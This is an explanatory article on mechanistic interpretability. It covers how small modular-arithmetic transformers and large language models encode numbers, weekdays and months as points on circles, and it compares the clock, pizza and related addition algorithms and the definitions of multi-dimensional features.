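# Circular representations in small modular-arithmetic networks and in large language models

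## What does it mean for a network to represent a number or a day as a point on a circle?

Some artificial neural networks use circular representations to encode things that repeat in a cycle, such as the days of the week or the hours on a clock. A running network holds each item as a vector, a long list of numbers, which can be pictured as a point in a space with one dimension per number. The representation is circular when the points lie on a circle in some plane of that space, in the items' cyclic order. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability, the field that tries to explain how the numbers inside a trained network produce its output, have found such circles in tiny networks that only do arithmetic and in large language models.

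### Counting that wraps round

Addition modulo p uses the numbers from 0 to p − 1 and returns to zero on reaching p, the modulus. The sum of a and b is the remainder when a + b is divided by p. Weekdays work this way with p = 7. If Monday is 0 and Sunday is 6, Friday plus four days is 4 + 4 = 8, which leaves a remainder of 1, or Tuesday. Months have modulus 12. The best-known small network uses modulus 113, so 55 + 71 gives 13, an example from the philosophical survey *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (Beckmann and Queloz, 2025).

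A clock face does such sums by geometry. It replaces the number with an angle, and an angle that passes a full turn wraps round without any separate step of division. The general recipe sends each number n to a point on a circle of radius 1:

n → (cos(2πkn/p), sin(2πkn/p))

Here 2π is a full turn in radians. The whole number k is the frequency, the number of times the point goes round the circle as n runs from 0 to p. The period, T = p/k, is how far n moves in one turn. We can therefore write the same point as (cos(2πn/T), sin(2πn/T)), which also works for ordinary numbers without a modulus. With T = 10, for instance, 3, 13 and 23 share a point, and the angle encodes the last digit.

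With p = 7, one step at frequency 1 is a seventh of a turn, about 51.4°, and one step at frequency 3 is three sevenths, about 154.3°.

| n | Day | Angle at k = 1 | Point at k = 1 | Angle at k = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Monday | 0° | (1, 0) | 0° |
| 1 | Tuesday | 51.4° | (0.62, 0.78) | 154.3° |
| 2 | Wednesday | 102.9° | (−0.22, 0.97) | 308.6° |
| 3 | Thursday | 154.3° | (−0.90, 0.43) | 102.9° |
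| 4 | Friday | 205.7° | (−0.90, −0.43) | 257.1° |
| 5 | Saturday | 257.1° | (−0.22, −0.97) | 51.4° |
| 6 | Sunday | 308.6° | (0.62, −0.78) | 205.7° |

Sorted by angle, the numbers at k = 1 are in calendar order, 0, 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, 6. At k = 3 the order is 0, 5, 3, 1, 6, 4, 2, or Monday, Saturday, Thursday, Tuesday, Sunday, Friday, Wednesday. Each number is the one before it plus 5, modulo 7, so the order is still cyclic, with a stride of five instead of one. The two codes hold the same information but place different days close together. Monday and Tuesday, which are neighbours at k = 1, are as far apart at k = 3 as seven evenly spaced points allow.

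One of the earliest pictures of a circular representation shows a stride of this kind. In *Grokking*, Power, Burda and colleagues (2022) trained small transformers on operations modulo 97. They plotted the output weights of a network that had learned addition, reduced to two dimensions. The circular structure became visible when they joined each number to the number 8 higher. A single circle at frequency 12 would give that order, because adding 8 would move a number 12 × 8 = 96 steps around a circle of 97, leaving it one step behind where it started.

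Adding b rotates every point by the same angle, 2πkb/p, because the angle of n + b is 2πk(n + b)/p = 2πkn/p + 2πkb/p. At k = 1, adding four days rotates the circle by 205.7°. This moves Friday from 205.7° to 411.4°, which is a full turn plus 51.4°, Tuesday's position. At k = 3, adding four days rotates the circle by 257.1° and moves Friday from 257.1° to 154.3°, which is again Tuesday's position.

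The codes for frequencies k and p − k are mirror images, so a modulus of 7 has three distinct frequencies and a modulus of 113 has 56. A frequency that shares a factor with the modulus puts different values at the same point. With twelve months, for example, k = 2 puts January and July in the same spot. This does not happen with prime moduli such as 7, 97 and 113.

The discrete Fourier transform gives these waves their general importance. Take any function f on p points, for example any list of seven values, one per day. For odd p there is exactly one way to write it as

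f(n) = a₀ + Σ [aₖ cos(2πkn/p) + bₖ sin(2πkn/p)], with k running from 1 to (p − 1)/2,

and the transform is the procedure that finds the coefficients. The first, a₀, is the average of f. Each aₖ is 2/p times the sum of f(n)·cos(2πkn/p) over all n, and bₖ is the same with sine in place of cosine. Seven values go in and seven coefficients come out, so the rewriting loses nothing. A function that is 1 on Monday and 0 on every other day needs all three frequencies in equal measure: it equals 1/7 + (2/7)[cos(2πn/7) + cos(4πn/7) + cos(6πn/7)]. A single smooth rise and fall over the week needs only the first.

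Researchers apply the Fourier transform to a network by treating each entry of its vectors as a function of n. An arbitrary lookup table spreads over all the frequencies. If the vectors instead have the form x(n) = c + u·cos(2πkn/p) + v·sin(2πkn/p), with fixed vectors c, u and v, only frequency k appears besides the constant term. The points then lie on a circle around c if u and v are perpendicular and equally long, or on an ellipse if they are only nearly so. A trained modular-addition network uses only a few of the possible frequencies, which are called its key frequencies.

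### Where the points sit inside a transformer

Most of the networks in question are transformers, the design behind the GPT, Gemini and Claude models. A transformer takes in text as tokens, which are words, pieces of words or single symbols. It looks up a vector for each token, called the embedding, which does not depend on the surrounding words. This embedding is the starting value of the residual stream, a vector at each token position to which every layer adds its output. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes the stream as a communication channel that does no processing of its own.

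The layers alternate between attention and MLP (multi-layer perceptron) layers. An attention layer moves information from one token position to another, with weights that depend on the vectors at those positions. An MLP layer works on one position at a time. It multiplies the vector by a matrix to produce a larger set of values, called neurons, applies a nonlinear function to each, such as one that sets negative values to zero, and multiplies the result by a second matrix to return it to the original size. After the last layer, the unembedding turns the vector at the final position into a score, or logit, for every possible next token.

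In a question about which day is four days after Friday, the vector at the word "Friday" is different from the vector at the end of the question, from which the model computes the answer. A circle at the first position therefore does not guarantee a circle at the second.

Any order the points have on the circle comes from training, not from the input. In the small arithmetic networks, each number is a separate token, and Power and colleagues point out that the network gets no decimal digits or other internal structure. It can learn how 5 relates to 6 only from the equations in which they occur. Similarly, nothing in the word "Tuesday" shows that it comes after Monday.

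### Finding a circle and testing it

The activation space is the space of all values that the vector at a given place in the network can take. It may have hundreds of dimensions in a small model and tens of thousands in a large one, too many to view directly, so the usual first step is principal component analysis (PCA). PCA finds the direction along which a set of points spreads most, then the direction at right angles to it that captures most of the remaining spread, and so on. Plotting the points along the first two directions gives the two-dimensional picture that keeps the most variation. PCA uses no labels, so it is rather striking when the days appear as a ring in the right order. But the directions of greatest spread may have nothing to do with days, and a circle can lie in a plane spanned by later directions.

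A linear probe is a function w·x + b, fitted on many labeled examples so that its value for an activation vector x predicts some property of the input. Fitting one probe to cos(2πn/T) and another to sin(2πn/T) tests for a circle of period T in the representation of a number n. The pair of directions that carry these two values is a Fourier feature. In *Arithmetic in the Wild*, Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026) fitted such pairs for periods from 1 to 150 to find which periods appear in a language model's activations.

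A successful probe shows that the information is present, but not that the network uses it. To test whether it does, researchers use an intervention, changing an activation while the network runs to see whether the output changes accordingly. Beckmann and Queloz describe a case where the two methods worked together. Othello-GPT is a transformer that learned the board game Othello from lists of moves alone. One team's linear probes for "black" and "white" discs did badly on it. A later team probed for "mine" and "yours" instead, from the side of the player to move, and its linear probes read every square with near-perfect accuracy. A failed probe may therefore mean only that researchers probed for the wrong quantity. Both teams also altered the encoded board, and the network produced moves that were legal on the altered board but illegal on the real one.

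A sparse autoencoder needs no label for what it should find. It is a second network, trained to rebuild activation vectors as sums of a few vectors from a large learned dictionary. Training minimises

‖x − D·ReLU(Ex)‖² + λ·(number of nonzero entries in ReLU(Ex)),

where E computes how much of each dictionary vector to use, ReLU sets negative amounts to zero, and the columns of D are the dictionary. The first term penalises poor reconstruction and the second penalises the use of many vectors at once, with λ setting the balance. (In practice a smoother penalty stands in for the count.) The hope is that each dictionary vector then matches one feature, a property of the input that the network encodes, though Beckmann and Queloz note that the reliability of the method is still in dispute. Circles are an awkward case for it, since the dictionary consists of single directions and a circle needs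 a plane.

PCA, probes and sparse autoencoders give evidence about the shape of a representation, and interventions test whether the network uses it. What the network computes with the representation and why training produced it are separate questions, and we can't answer either from a clean picture of a ring.

### One concept, one direction

Using single directions for the dictionary reflects a wider assumption, the linear representation hypothesis. In its simple form, it holds that a network encodes each concept as one direction in activation space, that how far a vector extends along that direction gives the concept's strength, and that the contributions of different concepts add up. *Relational Composition in Neural Networks* (2024) defines the hypothesis as the claim that networks encode information as a weighted sum of "feature vectors". A well-known example is a direction for the Golden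 Gate Bridge in Claude 3 Sonnet, a language model from Anthropic. Researchers found the direction with a sparse autoencoder, and when they forced its activation to ten times the normal maximum, the model replied to a question about its physical form by saying that it was the bridge.

A circle appears to break this rule. If the day of the week had a single direction, with Monday at one end and Sunday at the other, those two days would be the farthest apart, even though they are only one day apart in the week. The horizontal axis of the k = 1 circle in the table also fails on its own, because it gives the same value to Tuesday and Sunday (0.62), to Wednesday and Saturday (−0.22), and to Thursday and Friday (−0.90). A tilted axis can give each day a different value, but no single axis keeps every day next to both of its neighbours. That requires the second coordinate as well, and neither coordinate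 alone corresponds to anything a person would call a concept.

*Spokes, not a Ring* (Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim, 2026) calls the ring of weekdays the canonical example of a concept that language models represent by a geometric structure instead of a single direction. This may not conflict with the linear representation hypothesis, because a circle lies in a plane and two linear probes can read a point's position on it. Whether it does depends largely on which version of the hypothesis one means. The talk *What (and Why) is a Linear Representation?* calls the hypothesis "widely believed folk wisdom" and counts at least three distinct ideas in the literature that go by that name.

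### Grokking and the two findings

Small arithmetic networks first drew attention because of grokking, a long delay between memorising the training examples and generalising to new ones. A network gets almost all its training examples right early on, but its test accuracy, measured on examples it has not seen, stays near chance until much later. Power and colleagues first reported this. In their starkest case, a network trained on half of the table for division modulo 97 reached near-perfect accuracy on that half within 1,000 steps, but took close to a million to do so on the other half. The delay depends on scarce data. *A Systematic Empirical Study of Grokking* (2026) uses only 20% of the 9,409 sums modulo 97 for training, because networks given larger shares generalise without the delay.

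*Progress Measures for Grokking via Mechanistic Interpretability* (Nanda, Chan and colleagues, 2023) found that small transformers that had grokked modular addition place the inputs on circles at a few key frequencies and combine them using trigonometric identities. *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear* (Engels, Michaud and colleagues, 2024) found that large language models also place the days of the week and the months of the year on circles, and that intervening on those circles changes the models' answers to calendar questions. However, Feucht and colleagues later found that one of these models, Llama-3.1-8B, does the addition itself in a different encoding.

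## How do small networks use circles to add?

Researchers found circles in arithmetic networks before they knew how the networks used them. Liu, Kitouni and colleagues (2022), in *Towards Understanding Grokking*, traced generalisation to structured representations. These formed only in a "Goldilocks zone" of training settings, between those where a network only memorised and those where it failed to learn. Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Clock and the Pizza*, credit that work with an early report of circular embeddings. To add two numbers, a network with such embeddings must still combine two points on the circle into a third, using only matrix multiplications and a few simple nonlinear operations.

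### Adding angles by multiplying coordinates

Nanda and colleagues reverse-engineered one such network almost completely. It is a transformer with one attention layer, one MLP layer of 512 neurons and a residual stream of 128 numbers. The attention layer has four heads, which work in parallel and each compute their own attention weights. The input is three tokens, a, b and an equals sign, and the answer appears at the equals sign. With p = 113, there are 12,769 possible pairs of a and b. The network was trained on 30% of them and began to get the others right after about 10,000 of its 40,000 passes through the training data.

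The Fourier transform of the embeddings has substantial weight at only six of the 56 possible frequencies. Five of these, k = 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52, reappear in the later parts of the network. Each number therefore has a position on each of five circles, one per frequency. The number 1 is 44.6° from 0 on the k = 14 circle and 165.7° from 0 on the k = 52 circle.

Write w for 2πk/p, the angle of one step. To add b to a, the network must get from the angles wa and wb to the angle w(a + b). However, it holds coordinates, not angles, and adding the coordinates of two points does not add their angles. The way round this is a pair of identities from school trigonometry:

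cos(w(a + b)) = cos(wa)·cos(wb) − sin(wa)·sin(wb)

sin(w(a + b)) = sin(wa)·cos(wb) + cos(wa)·sin(wb)

In the example 55 + 71 at k = 14, the number 55 is at 293.1°, with coordinates (0.39, −0.92), and 71 is at 286.7°, with coordinates (0.29, −0.96). The first identity gives 0.11 − 0.88 = −0.77 and the second gives −0.26 − 0.38 = −0.64. The point (−0.77, −0.64) is at 219.8°, the angle for the right answer, 13.

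A third identity compares this point with each candidate answer c:

cos(w(a + b − c)) = cos(w(a + b))·cos(wc) + sin(w(a + b))·sin(wc)

The result is 1 when c is the right answer and less than 1 for every other c, so it can serve as a score. The network adds these scores across its five frequencies to get the logit for c.

| Step | What comes out | Linear or not |
|---|---|---|
| Embedding | cos(wa), sin(wa), cos(wb), sin(wb) | Linear (a lookup in a matrix) |
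| Attention and MLP | cos(w(a + b)), sin(w(a + b)) | Nonlinear (products of a-terms and b-terms) |
| Output weights | cos(w(a + b − c)) for every c | Linear (cos(wc) and sin(wc) are fixed weights) |
| Output weights | The sum over the key frequencies | Linear |

No linear operation can compute the second row. A linear function of the two embeddings has the form f(a) + g(b), so raising b by one changes it by the same amount whatever a is. However, raising b by one increases cos(w(a + b)) for some values of a and decreases it for others. The third identity also contains products, but one factor in each is constant for a given c, so a linear operation is enough.

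A transformer can multiply a-terms by b-terms in two places. An attention head multiplies the vectors it moves by weights that depend on the input, and the nonlinearity of the MLP's neurons can approximate a product. Nanda and colleagues found that two of the four heads compute something close to a degree-2 polynomial, a sum of terms like cos(wa)·cos(wb), at a single frequency. The other two heads mostly amplify the embeddings. Nanda and colleagues named the whole procedure Fourier multiplication, but it is better known as the clock algorithm, a name from Zhong and colleagues.

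### The evidence for the clock

The product of the MLP's output weights and the unembedding is a single matrix that maps the 512 neurons to the 113 logits. Its rank, or number of independent directions, could be as high as 113, but in the trained network it is approximately 10. Ten waves, a cosine and a sine over c for each of the five key frequencies, reproduce the matrix with an error below 0.55% of its size. The output therefore depends almost entirely on ten weighted sums of the neurons.

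If the network runs the clock algorithm, those ten sums should be multiples of cos(w(a + b)) and sin(w(a + b)). They nearly are, since a single term of this form accounts for between 93.2% and 98.2% of each sum's variance over all pairs (a, b). The final logits also fit the algorithm. A formula with five fitted coefficients explains 95% of the variance across the roughly 1.44 million logits, one for each combination of a, b and c.

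Most neurons also respond mainly to a single frequency. For 433 of the 512, a degree-2 polynomial at one frequency explains over 85% of the variance. The 44 neurons at k = 14 contribute only waves of frequency 14 to the logits, and the other groups do the same for their own frequencies. The network therefore computes with each of the five circles nearly separately and combines the results only in the final sum.

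Nanda and colleagues also altered parts of the network and measured the loss, the negative logarithm of the probability that the network gives to the right answer. The intact network had a loss of 2.4 × 10⁻⁷, while random guessing among 113 answers would give 4.73. Replacing the 433 neurons with their polynomials raised the loss by only 3%. When they kept just the ten directions, the loss fell to half that of the intact network. Removing only those directions raised it to 5.27, which is worse than guessing.

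Deleting any one of the key frequencies from the logits raised the loss substantially, while deleting any other frequency did no harm. Deleting everything except the key frequencies cut the loss by 70%, probably because the deleted components included remnants of memorisation, which add noise.

This detailed evidence comes from one network, though networks with other depths, prime moduli and shares of training data gave broadly similar results. Riemenschneider and Frank (2026) studied many more networks in *Leaving the Cave by Breaking the Symmetry*. They trained transformers of the same size on modular arithmetic in two invented languages, each with its own tokens for the same 113 numbers. They used five training conditions, each with different operations to learn, and analysed 20 successful networks per condition. In each network, they picked the five frequencies with the most energy in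 the MLP neurons.

The retention test kept only the mean of the neurons' activations and five frequency components. Networks that had learned only addition kept an accuracy of 1.000. The opposite test removed only those five components, and accuracy fell by 0.992, to about chance. The lowest accuracy in the retention test was 0.941, in networks that had also learned to pick the larger of two numbers. Across conditions, a few frequencies are nearly sufficient for the arithmetic and are necessary for it.

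The bilingual networks also show that addition does little to determine how a circle is labelled. In the addition-only networks, the answers in both languages lay in nearly the same eight-dimensional subspace, with an overlap of 0.944 (1 means identical), but the vectors for the same number in the two languages pointed in unrelated directions. If a + b = c modulo 113, multiplying all three numbers by the same nonzero factor gives another true sum. This relabelling can turn a circle of frequency 1 into one of any other frequency, so the task itself does not favour k = 14 over k = 15.

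### Why one circle is not enough

In principle, a single circle gives the right answer the top score. With k = 1 alone, the right answer scores 1 and its neighbour scores cos(2π/113), so the lead is only about 0.0015. The network would have to multiply this lead by an enormous factor to be confident, and weight decay, a training penalty on large weights, discourages that.

Changing the frequency doesn't help, because 113 points on a circle have the same spacing whatever their order. Some wrong answer is always one spacing away from the right one, and the frequency only changes which wrong answer that is. At k = 14, the closest wrong answers are the numbers 8 above and 8 below the right answer. They are 42 above and below at k = 35, 11 at k = 41, 35 at k = 42 and 50 at k = 52.

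Adding the five scores therefore separates them. With equal weights the right answer gets 5. Its neighbour gets

0.71 − 0.37 − 0.65 − 0.69 − 0.97 = −1.97,

a lead of nearly 7. Other wrong answers come closer than the neighbour does. The strongest are the numbers 16 above and 16 below the right answer, which score about 2.59, because 16 steps happen to bring three of the five circles almost back to where they started. The lead that matters is thus about 2.41, which is still more than 1,500 times the lead from a single circle. In the real network the weights are not quite equal: k = 42 and k = 52 count for about one and a half times as much as the other three.

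How many circles does a network need as the modulus grows? McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025), in *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, proved that m frequencies chosen at random give the right answer a lead of more than δm over every rival, with probability at least ρ, if

m > [2 ln p − 2 ln(2 − 2ρ)] / [ln(π/δ) − 1].

With p = 113, ρ = 0.9 and δ = 0.1, six frequencies are enough, and nine are enough for a modulus a hundred times larger. This number grows with the logarithm of p. The number of frequencies in trained networks also grew roughly logarithmically across moduli of very different sizes. Networks with one frequency appeared only rarely, at the edge of the range of training settings.

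### Averaging instead of multiplying

The clock is not the only method that produces waves in a + b, and the retention test would give the same result for any of them. Zhong and colleagues trained two kinds of one-layer transformer on addition modulo 59. One had ordinary attention, as in the network with p = 113. In the other, they held the attention weights constant, so attention could only add the two embeddings, and the MLP received only their sum. This removes one of the two places where products can arise. Both networks formed circular embeddings and solved the task.

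The sum of two points on a circle, divided by two, is the midpoint of the line between them. In coordinates it is

½(Eₐ + E_b) = cos(w(a − b)/2) · (cos(w(a + b)/2), sin(w(a + b)/2)),

where Eₐ and E_b are the two points. The vector on the right has a direction that depends only on a + b, and the factor in front, which sets the length, depends only on a − b. All pairs with the same sum therefore have their midpoints on one line through the centre. On an ordinary clock face, for instance, 1 + 3, 12 + 4 and 10 + 6 all come to 4, and their midpoints all lie on the line from 2 to 8. The lines for different sums cut the disc into slices, hence the name pizza algorithm.

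What remains is to turn a line into an answer. The midpoint's angle is half of w(a + b), and since the factor in front can be negative, the midpoint may lie on either side of the centre. Taking absolute values removes the sign, and the approximation

|cos t| − |sin t| ≈ cos 2t

doubles the angle. The two sides agree exactly at every multiple of 45° and never differ by more than about 0.17. With t = w(a + b)/2, the network gets |cos(w(a − b)/2)|·cos(w(a + b)), and the same trick with axes turned by 45° gives the sine. An absolute value is easy for an MLP, since |x| = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x). (The trained networks use a more complicated combination of absolute values than this two-term version.) The output weights then produce, for each answer c,

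|cos(w(a − b)/2)| · cos(w(a + b − c)).

This is the clock's score multiplied by a factor between 0 and 1 that depends on how far apart the inputs are. The factor is a weakness because opposite inputs average to the centre of the circle, whatever their sum. On a clock face, 1 and 7 are opposite, as are 2 and 8, so both pairs have the same midpoint even though their sums are 8 and 10. An odd modulus has no exact opposites, but with p = 59 and k = 1 the factor still drops to 0.027 for inputs 29 apart.

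Using several circles again helps, because a pair that is nearly opposite at one frequency usually isn't at another. For each of its three main circles, the trained network also had a helper circle at twice the frequency, where points that are opposite on the main circle nearly coincide. With all six circles, the network reached 100% accuracy. The helpers mattered little by the end of training, and on their own they gave only 16.7% accuracy.

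### Telling the two algorithms apart

Since both algorithms start from the same ring of embeddings, Zhong and colleagues had to look elsewhere for the difference. They used two measures.

Gradient symmetricity compares how a logit responds to small changes in the embedding of a and in the embedding of b. It is the average cosine similarity between the logit's gradients with respect to the two embeddings, and it equals 1 when the gradients always point in the same direction. In the pizza algorithm, only the sum of the embeddings matters, so the same small change to either one has the same effect. In the clock algorithm, the effect of changing a's embedding depends on the coordinates of b, and vice versa, so the gradients generally differ.

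Distance irrelevance is the typical spread of the right answer's logit among pairs with the same a − b, divided by its spread over all pairs. A value near 0 means that the distance between the inputs determines almost all of the variation in that logit, as expected from the pizza's extra factor. Pizza networks typically fall between 0 and 0.4 and clock networks between 0.4 and 1.

They also reduced each network's embeddings to its main circles and measured what accuracy survived.

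| | Constant attention | Learned attention |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient symmetricity | 99.37% | 33.36% |
| Distance irrelevance | 0.17 | 0.85 |
| Accuracy with three circles kept | 91.4% | 100% |

With just one circle, the constant-attention network was 32.8% accurate, and its accuracy fell to zero at particular values of a − b. The logits also support the pizza algorithm. For each of the network's three main circles in isolation, the pizza formula explained over 99% of the variance in the logits, while the clock formula explained about 75%.

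Zhong and colleagues then mixed constant and learned attention in varying proportions. As the share of learned attention rose, the networks changed from the pizza pattern to the clock pattern, at a point that also depended on their width. Some networks may be hybrids in which some circles follow the pizza pattern and others follow the clock pattern.

Only 34.31% of the one-layer transformers that solved the task perfectly had embeddings that met the criterion for a circle. With two to four layers, the share was between 6% and 12%. The criterion requires the first four principal components to match pure waves to 99.5%, so some of the other networks may contain imperfect circles. But others had embeddings on a line or on a three-dimensional curve, and nobody has yet worked out what those networks compute.

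### Squaring a sum

Both of these accounts describe what training produced. Gromov (2023), in *Grokking modular arithmetic*, instead wrote down weights that solve the task and then checked whether training finds them. His network is simpler. It has one hidden layer and no attention, and its neurons square their input instead of applying ReLU. A neuron of frequency k receives

cos(wa + φ₁) + cos(wb + φ₂),

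where φ₁ and φ₂ are fixed shifts, or phases. Squaring a sum produces a cross term, because (x + y)² = x² + 2xy + y², and here the cross term is

2·cos(wa + φ₁)·cos(wb + φ₂) = cos(w(a + b) + φ₁ + φ₂) + cos(w(a − b) + φ₁ − φ₂).

The network needs the first of these waves. The weight from the neuron to answer c is cos(wc + φ₃), with φ₃ = φ₁ + φ₂. This cancels the phases in the wanted term, so every neuron contributes a positive multiple of cos(w(a + b − c)). The unwanted terms keep a leftover phase. If φ₁ and φ₂ are random and there are many neurons, these leftover phases are spread around the circle, and the unwanted terms nearly cancel when summed.

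Networks trained by plain gradient descent came close to this formula. Their weights were periodic, and φ₁ + φ₂ − φ₃ clustered tightly around zero. They needed fewer neurons than the formula does, because training can adjust the phases to cancel better than random ones. The same weights work with ReLU in place of squaring, but only in a wider network.

Gromov's network, like the pizza algorithm, adds first and then applies its nonlinearity, but the distance between the inputs doesn't weaken its score because each neuron has separate phases, φ₁ and φ₂, for the two inputs. If we force these phases to be equal in every neuron, some of the unwanted terms no longer cancel, and the score becomes cos²(w(a − b)/2)·cos(w(a + b − c)), which has almost the same flaw as the pizza algorithm's score. A network that adds two embeddings from the same table cannot easily avoid this flaw, because a and b reach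 each neuron through the same weights.

Gromov's solution also differs in that it uses every available frequency, while the transformer with p = 113 uses five. McCracken and colleagues found that networks with one hidden layer and no learned embedding use all the frequencies. Adding either a learned embedding or a second hidden layer reduces the number to a handful, though they could not explain why.

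### Are these really different algorithms?

Two papers from 2025 argue that the differences have been overstated. McCracken and colleagues propose that all these networks carry out one abstract procedure, modelled on the Chinese Remainder Theorem, which recovers a number from its remainders when divided by smaller numbers with no common factor. For example, 10 is the only whole number from 0 to 90 that leaves a remainder of 3 when divided by 7 and a remainder of 10 when divided by 13.

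A prime modulus such as 113 has no factors besides 1 and itself, so shortlists of this kind can only be approximate. A neuron of frequency k is active for sums that fall on one arc of the k-circle. At k = 14, neighbouring numbers on the circle differ by 8, so the arc might contain 5, 13 and 21. McCracken and colleagues call such a set an approximate coset. Each frequency gives a different set, and the right answer is the number that lies in all of them. This is another way to describe the margin calculation above.

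They support this by fitting the neurons' inputs before the nonlinearity. In the first layer, these inputs are almost always a wave in *a* plus a wave in *b*, as in Gromov's formula, whether the network is a plain MLP or one that supposedly uses the pizza or clock algorithm. Replacing the neurons with these fits generally preserved accuracy across a wide range of training settings. With modulus 66, where exact shortlists do exist, all the architectures tended to learn the frequencies that give them.

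The networks do share a template, but it is rather loose. An arc of any length counts as an approximate coset, and any neuron that thresholds a single wave is active on an arc. Almost any network whose neurons each use one frequency would therefore fit the template. McCracken and colleagues say that very different clock or pizza circuits can compute the same features, so their unification holds at a level of description that does not distinguish multiplying from averaging.

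Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025), in *On the geometry and topology of representations*, deny that trained networks use the clock algorithm at all. They downloaded the models that Zhong and colleagues had published as examples of the clock and pizza algorithms. For each model, they took all the neurons of one frequency and plotted their inputs over every pair (a, b). The points would lie on a thin ring if attention had already added the angles. Instead, in both models they filled a disc, as the midpoints of pairs of points on a circle do, with over 99% of the variance in two dimensions. The neurons in both models also responded most strongly when a and b were close together.

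A study of 703 trained networks supports the same conclusion. The researchers recorded the pair (a, b) that activated each neuron most, and compared the architectures by the distribution of these pairs. On their measure, where 0 means identical, networks with ordinary and constant attention were 0.024 apart, and a plain MLP that adds the embeddings was about 0.1 from either. The paper proves that the points form a disc if each neuron has the same phase for a and for b, and a torus, a surface with one circle for a and another for b, if the phases are independent. An MLP that receives the two embeddings side by side, instead of added together, produces the torus.

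This is strong evidence about the input to the first layer of neurons, and it counts against the idea that attention does the multiplying. But Zhong and colleagues measured differences in gradient symmetricity and distance irrelevance between the two kinds of network. Those differences are in how the logits behave, and a shared disc at an earlier stage doesn't remove them. If a network's logits carried the full pizza factor, the clock formula could explain at most 8/π², or about 81%, of their variance. It explained about 75% in the constant-attention network and 95% in the network with p = 113, so the latter's output is mostly free of the factor. The findings about the input and the output may both hold if the network first averages the embeddings and its ReLU neurons then even out most of the dependence on distance. Nobody seems to have traced this step by step in a single network.

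Different algorithms can thus use the same circular embedding. Even if Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues are right about attention, two networks with the same ring of embeddings form either a disc or a torus, depending only on whether the architecture adds the two input vectors or places them side by side. Unlike the torus, the disc gives the network a weak signal for inputs on opposite sides of the circle.

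## What was found for days and months in large language models?

Circles are easy to spot in the small arithmetic networks because those networks only do addition. A large language model learns to predict text of every kind, so its activations represent much more than the day of the week, and anyone who looks at enough planes through the activation space may eventually see something like a ring. Engels and colleagues therefore began by defining what makes several dimensions a single feature. They then searched two language models for such features and tested whether the models use them in calendar arithmetic. They presented the work at the machine-learning conference ICLR in 2025. The first version, from 2024, had a bolder title, *Not All Language Model Features Are Linear*.

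### When several dimensions make one feature

Engels and colleagues define a feature as a function that maps a subset of inputs to points in a space of one or more dimensions. The feature is active on that subset and inactive on all other inputs. A weekday feature, for example, would be active on words like "Tuesday" and inactive on most others.

We can plot any two unrelated one-dimensional features against each other, so having two dimensions is not enough to make something a two-dimensional feature. Latitude and longitude are one example, if knowing a place's latitude gives no information about its longitude. The language of a word is another, if the network has one direction for each language. A French word then uses only the French direction, so the directions are never active together.

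The definition excludes both cases. A feature is reducible if some rotation R and shift c turn it into two parts, Rf + c = (a, b), that meet at least one of these conditions:

- The parts are statistically independent, so p(a, b) = p(a)·p(b). The feature is then separable.
- The distribution of points is a sum, w·p₁(a, b) + (1 − w)·p₂(a, b), with w greater than 0. The two pieces do not overlap, and b is zero everywhere in the first piece. The feature is then a mixture.

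A feature is irreducible if no rotation and shift does either.

Real activations are noisy, so Engels and colleagues replaced these yes-or-no conditions with two measures. The separability index is

S(f) = min I(a; b),

where I is the mutual information, the number of bits that knowing a reveals about b. The minimum runs over all rotations and all ways of dividing the dimensions into two groups. The index is zero if some choice of axes makes the parts independent, and it is high if every choice leaves them entangled.

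The ε-mixture index is

M_ε(f) = max over v and c of P(|v·f + c| < ε·√E[(v·f + c)²]).

The index is the largest share of the points that a thin band can contain when laid across the cloud of points at any angle and in any position. The band's half-width is ε times the typical distance of the points from its centre line, and Engels and colleagues used ε = 0.1 when they ranked features. *Notes on Geometry Papers* gives the example of a supposedly two-dimensional feature that uses one axis on 60% of tokens and the other axis on the remaining 40%. A band along the first axis contains the 60%, so the index is about 0.60.

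An irreducible feature therefore has a high separability index and a low mixture index. In tests on artificial data, Engels and colleagues got a mixture index of 0.64 for a reducible feature and 0.18 for an irreducible one.

They also used the definition to revise the superposition hypothesis, which explains how a network stores more features than it has dimensions. A space of d dimensions has only d directions at exact right angles to each other, but if the angles can be slightly off, the number of directions can grow exponentially with d. In the original hypothesis, activations are sums of many features along such nearly perpendicular directions. In the revised one, each feature can have its own small subspace, such as a plane.

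Larger features cost room. For features of up to m dimensions that overlap by no more than δ, Engels and colleagues proved that a network can fit at least

(1/m)·exp(C·d·δ²/m²)

of them, where C is a constant. Going from lines to planes divides the exponent by four. They suggest that a network therefore has a strong incentive to squeeze each feature into as few dimensions as possible. But the upper limit they proved is far above this guaranteed number, and the proof treats every feature as having the maximum dimension, so the real cost could be much smaller.

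### Testing the definition on simple shapes

Engels and colleagues do not apply their definition to exact polygons or to codes with several frequencies, but doing so takes only short calculations and shows what the definition can and can't distinguish.

If the seven days are equally likely and lie at the corners of a regular heptagon, a line through any two corners contains two sevenths of the points. We can rotate and shift the axes so that b is zero on this line and nonzero at the other five points, which meets the condition for a mixture. The same argument works for any finite set of points, so the definition, read literally, makes every feature with finitely many values reducible, including the weekday circle.

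A band with ε = 0.1 can contain two corners of the heptagon but never three, because even three neighbouring corners are too far from lying on one line. The softened index is therefore 2/7, or 0.29. A one-hot code, by contrast, gives each day its own perpendicular axis. The hyperplane where the Monday coordinate is zero contains every day except Monday, so the index for this code is 6/7, or 0.86.

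| Equally likely points | Independent parts? | Mixture index (ε = 0.1) |
|---|---|---|
| Unbroken circle | No | 0.22 |
| Twelve corners of a regular polygon | No | 3/12 = 0.25 |
| Seven corners of a regular polygon | No | 2/7 = 0.29 |
| Four corners of a square | Yes | 2/4 = 0.50 |
| One-hot code for seven items | No | 6/7 = 0.86 |

If a square's sides are parallel to the axes, its corners are (1, 1), (1, −1), (−1, 1) and (−1, −1), up to scale, and the two coordinates vary independently. So if a model spaced the four seasons evenly around a circle, the definition would count this as two independent yes-or-no features, even though the seasons would be in the right cyclic order.

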